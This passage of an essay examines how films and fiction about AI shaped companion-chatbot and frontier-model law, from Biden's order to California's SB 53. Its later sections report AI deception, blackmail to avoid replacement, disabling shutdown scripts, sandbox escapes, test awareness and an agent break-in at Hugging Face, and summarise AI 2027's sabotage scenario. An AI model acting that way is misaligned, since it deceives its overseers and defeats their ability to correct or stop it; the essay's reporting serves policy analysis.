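| Garcia sues, October 2024 | 6 months | 11 months |

The comparison is unfair to the film, because there was little to regulate for most of those 11 years. Replika did not exist until 2017, and chatbots that could keep up a convincing relationship reached a mass audience only after 2022. Lawmakers in 2014 would have had to guess what the product would be. If they had followed the film's plot, they might have protected adults from chatbots that end the relationship.

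That harm has since occurred. Users described grief when Replika removed erotic conversation in February 2023 and when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. None of the American duties described here protects users when a company changes or withdraws a companion.

Officials sometimes acted without waiting for a death. In February 2023, weeks before the report from Belgium, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. It could act quickly because it used existing privacy law.

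The European Parliament had noticed the danger even earlier. Its 2017 resolution on robots, which raised the idea of electronic persons, asked for special attention to emotional attachment between people and robots, particularly among children, the elderly and people with disabilities. Its preamble mentions Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his statue, but not *Her*. Parliament did not ask for a specific rule on attachment, and the EU's AI Act, adopted seven years later, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI but has no provision specifically on attachment. The warning was also about machines with bodies. Replika, which opened to the public nine months after the vote, would not have met Parliament's definition of a smart robot because it had no body.

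## Runaway AI on screen and the laws on frontier models

Companion chatbots run on general-purpose AI models. Separate rules cover the most capable of these, known as frontier models, because officials fear that one might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Fiction about rogue machines has come up on both sides of this debate. Journalists credited a film with prompting an American president's order on AI, and a year later opponents of a California bill attacked the bill as science fiction.

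### Another film night at Camp David

Forty years after Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* there. Its villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. The Associated Press reported the screening on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI, in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden, told the AP that if Biden hadn't been concerned already, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

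Reed was an eyewitness, so his account is better evidence than the retellings of Reagan's question, but he claimed very little. He seems to have assumed that Biden was already worried before the film. Other outlets soon made the claim stronger. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) said the screening had "particularly alarmed" the president, and Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, presented the film as the start of his concern about AI.

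*Dead Reckoning* opened on 12 July 2023. By then a good deal was under way:

- In October 2022 the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- In January 2023 the government's standards agency, NIST, had issued a framework for managing AI risks.
- In March 2023 OpenAI had published safety tests of its GPT-4 model, including whether it could copy itself and acquire resources.
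- In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies had come to the White House to discuss safety.

On 21 July, nine days after the film opened, seven companies publicly promised to test their models for biological and cyber risks before release. The White House must have negotiated most of these commitments before the film came out.

The order's strongest duties fell on companies. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required a company to tell the government about any model it trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The company also had to report how it protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report those too. Very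 few companies had a cluster close to this size, which at full capacity would take about 12 days to reach the threshold for models.

The Entity is a government weapon that spies from several countries compete to control, while the order dealt mainly with private companies. The closest match is in the order's definition of a dangerous model, which lists help with biological and other weapons, automated cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last describes the Entity well. Companies also had to report whether their tests had found a possibility of "self-replication".

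But someone who had never seen the film would understand both phrases, and GPT-4's testers had looked for the same behaviour four months before the film opened. In one of their tests, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out software, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked whether it was a robot. Much of the rest of the order covered discrimination, privacy and jobs. The film doesn't deal with these subjects, but labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House on them.

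Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed his own, which asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Testing is now voluntary, but Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Trump's order includes these tasks even though he has no film night on record.

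### "Science, not science-fiction"

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would mainly have required developers to send the state attorney general their plans for preventing catastrophes and to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

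Opponents compared the bill to science fiction almost immediately. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said the existence of such a bill seemed like science fiction. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that some prominent industry figures who had earlier raised safety concerns were now dismissing them as science fiction. Andrew Ng, who used to lead the Google Brain research group, told KQED that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". After the veto, Ng (2024), in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, called for rules "based on science, not science-fiction" and accused the bill's supporters of using stories about superintelligence to advance their agendas.

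On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. In the letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she also argued that the bill relied on safety standards that did not exist yet. A group of California Democrats in Congress repeated the complaint about "hypothetical existential risks" a week later, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

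People who call a risk science fiction usually mean that nobody has seen it happen and nobody can explain how it would, using only what is already known to work. They rarely mean that a film plot can never come true. Their claim can be checked against evidence, but calling the risk science fiction skips that check, which makes science-fictionalization convenient for anyone who would rather not have the argument.

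Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) replied to investors who had used the phrase "science fiction scenarios". In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they argued that if the risks were really fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. One of the four, Stuart Russell, had made *Slaughterbots*, which had also been called science fiction. Their argument is only half right, because a company pays for tests and lawyers whether or not a catastrophe happens. Few start-ups would have paid these costs directly, given the $100 million threshold. Ng made the better point that large companies might stop sharing models that small ones build on.

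Some critics of Wiener's bill objected to provisions it did not contain. Its "kill switch" requirement applied only to models the developer directly controlled, but Lofgren warned that it would let a developer shut down other people's products at any time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the kill switch among the provisions that opponents misdescribed. Switches that stop a malfunctioning machine are common in factories as well as in films about computers.

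Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 without calling it science fiction. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, however they were used, and so might give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. The science fiction label may have made the veto easier, but his office had also faced heavy lobbying from both sides, and his stated reasons would make sense without the label.

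### What passed instead

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Fortune (2024) had listed among SB 1047's opponents, was one of its three leaders. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the bill a "weaker sequel". The state senate had passed it by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

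New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

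None of these three laws requires a government licence or orders a pause. Their main duties have close relatives in older industries:

| Duty | Where | Relative in another industry | What rests on an imagined catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York | Chemical plants' risk plans | In California, the risks the framework must cover |
| Report serious incidents | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | Employers' reports of workplace deaths | In California, the size of harm that counts, apart from injuries |
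| Independent audit every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Chemical plants' safety audits, at least every three years | Nothing in the duty itself |
| Report a model that deceives its developer | California | None | Whether the deception raises the risk of a catastrophe |

Planning for a disaster that has not happened is normal in other industries. American plants that hold large amounts of a toxic gas have to calculate what would happen if their biggest tank emptied in ten minutes. But there is more evidence behind that worst case. Gas leaks have killed thousands of people, most of them at Bhopal in India in 1984, and engineers can calculate how far a cloud will spread. Lofgren was right that nobody can do the same calculation for a model that escapes control, although a law that makes companies publish what they know is one way to get better numbers.

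The weaker part of SB 53 is the threshold for reporting. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident". Suppose a company found that its agents had done what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face in July 2026, and that nobody was hurt:

1. Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, counts only if it leads to death or injury.
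2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts, and the statute's list of such risks includes unsupervised cyberattacks. But it sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.
4. Deception counts if the model used it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

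Only the fourth might apply, and a company could dispute every part of it. The law therefore probably would not require a report of an incident that led to a Senate hearing. This is close to anchoring, because the drafters set the bar at the disaster they feared and so left out most of the smaller failures that could warn of one. By contrast, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. Legislators had few real incidents to work from in September 2025, though. The statute requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, such as "frontier model", but not of its definition of an incident.

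### Whether films tilt the law against AI

The think tank ITIF told policymakers as early as 2016 not to take their ideas about AI from films (*Policymakers, Don't Take Your Clues from "Techno-pocalypse" Movies*). Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argues more fully that pessimistic stories sell better, so audiences see few good outcomes. It says voters and officials then treat a new technology as guilty until proven innocent and think of stopping or banning it. Critics of pauses add that a pause would be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer the status quo, and that licences would slow innovation.

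In the survey experiments, film references hardly changed what most people wanted, so this claim has little support as an account of public opinion. It explains these laws even less well. California, New York and Illinois passed neither a pause nor licensing, and the people who brought science fiction into the debate over SB 1047 were mostly trying to stop the bill.

Even if films did make people afraid, that would not show that the fear was exaggerated. To show that it was, the 2022 article relied on experts such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that fears of runaway AI "aren't even remotely well grounded". Four years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was far from a conquest but a good deal more than Brooks's statement would suggest. A film is not evidence for or against a danger, so dismissing a danger because it features in films is the reverse of the error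 Yudkowsky described.

Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* gives a simpler reason why fiction keeps coming up. Human history has few examples of technology threatening everyone, so experts and ordinary citizens draw on the examples they can remember, which are often fictional. Telling them to stop leaves them with no comparison unless someone supplies a better one. Bengio and colleagues suggested aircraft and medicines, which governments and industry made much safer through deliberate effort.

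### Present harms and future ones

Some academics make a complaint similar to Lofgren's about neglected harms, arguing that talk of extinction uses up attention that victims of existing systems need. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that AI could wipe out humanity, a call from the investor Marc Andreessen to build AI as fast as possible, and a text from the DAIR institute that focuses on marginalized communities. They argue that each narrative narrows the policies that seem possible. In their view, warnings of extinction favour central control, Andreessen's optimism leaves no room for regulation, and some critics of present harms come close to treating reform as futile. Their method is a close reading of one text per camp, which can show what each text proposes but not whether it affected any law.

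California's record goes against the idea that fear of AI catastrophe crowds out action on present harms. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI in the same month he rejected SB 1047. In 2025 he signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, the law on companion chatbots. Public concern does not seem to be a fixed quantity either. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

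The evidence for crowding out is stronger where two harms come from the same technology and compete for a place in the same bill. Texas made election deepfakes a crime four years before sexual ones. Even in that case, extinction was not involved, and the harm addressed first was one that lawyers and legislators had imagined in some detail.

People who take long-term AI risks seriously reply that present harms were once science fiction too. In a 1953 comic, robots discriminate against each other by the colour of their casing. In Isaac Asimov's 1958 story "All the Troubles of the World", a computer predicts that a man will commit a crime, the authorities confine him to his house, and the computer then reports that the crime has become more likely. For half a century, someone could have dismissed biased algorithms and predictive policing as fantasy.

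The reply answers anyone who takes a harm's fictional origin as proof that it is unreal, but it doesn't show which of the remaining fictions will come true. Writers of the same period also described teleportation and faster-than-light travel, so the selection problem applies here as it does to *Star Trek*'s communicators.

### A scenario written for officials

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. In the story, OpenBrain uses each AI system to build the next, until one of them secretly works against its makers while appearing to help with safety research. Staff find evidence of this, and the story splits into two endings. In one, they press on for fear of falling behind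 China, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Separate forecasts of computing power and AI progress support the story, and some of its writers expected events to take longer than the title suggests. It is therefore part forecast and part fiction, and its two endings make it harder to treat as a prophecy than *The Terminator*.

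JD Vance, the US vice president, is the best-known official to have read *AI 2027*, as he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. In the scenario, that fear leads to the worse ending. Robert Work had drawn a similar worry from *The Terminator* nine years earlier. Although *AI 2027* was carefully researched, it apparently did no better than the film at convincing an official of the remedy.

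No law mentions *AI 2027*, but one duty in SB 53 closely matches its scenario. Large developers have to assess the risk that a model they use only inside the company will get around their oversight, and send the state a summary, normally every three months. The danger in *AI 2027* begins inside the company, before the public knows the model exists, whereas in a typical film it begins when the machine gets loose in the world. The law's wording is not good evidence that *AI 2027* influenced it, because companies already tested and used new models internally before releasing them, and safety researchers had been writing about that for some time. Whatever its source, the duty looks sensible after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which started in a test environment.

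### What testers have seen

In 2025 researchers repeatedly saw models deceive people or evade limits, mostly in staged situations. Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many of the models threatened to expose him. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that some models disabled a script that was about to shut down their computer while they still had maths problems to solve.

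Results from 2026 are better in one respect. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 percent of cases in one test. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, it may not behave well elsewhere.

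| | *Dead Reckoning* | *AI 2027* | Observed in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | A government | A private company | Private companies |
| Where it goes wrong | At sea, then everywhere | Inside the company | Mostly in tests |
| Deception | False sonar readings, imitated voices | Hidden sabotage of safety research | Lies, threats and concealed actions |
| Apparent aim | Control of the world's information | Its own goals, which differ from its makers' | Often to finish a task; in staged cases, to avoid replacement |
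| Worst result | A world at the machine's mercy | Human extinction, in one ending | Break-ins at other organizations |

Both the imagined and the observed failures involve deception, which opponents of SB 1047 would have found the most cinematic part. The motives differ, and the observed ones can be mundane, such as disabling an off switch to keep working on a maths problem. The definitions in SB 53 can cover such cases because they refer to a model's behaviour and not its motives.

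### Stories the models have read

Language models learn by predicting text, including decades of stories in which an AI lies to its makers and fights to stay switched on. When testers place a model in a scene like the one at the invented firm, it may simply continue the scene as such stories usually go. If so, fiction would be a small part of the cause of the harm, as well as a way of describing it.

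*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) gives evidence that stories can affect how an AI model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on different kinds of text and then checked their conduct. Training on stories about AIs that behave well reduced misbehaviour, and so did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but did not help in separate audits.

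The finding that good stories help does not prove that bad ones did the damage, because models also learn from emails, novels and court records in which people deceive and blackmail each other. Still, the finding is awkward for anyone who uses fiction as a warning. *AI 2027* is free to read online and explains in detail how a model might fool its developers, so it could easily end up in the training text of the systems it warns about.

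Companies can filter stories about runaway AI out of their training data or outweigh them with better ones, and for now the choice is theirs. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, chiefly so that copyright holders can protect their rights. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they reduce catastrophic risk, but has no specific rule on training data.
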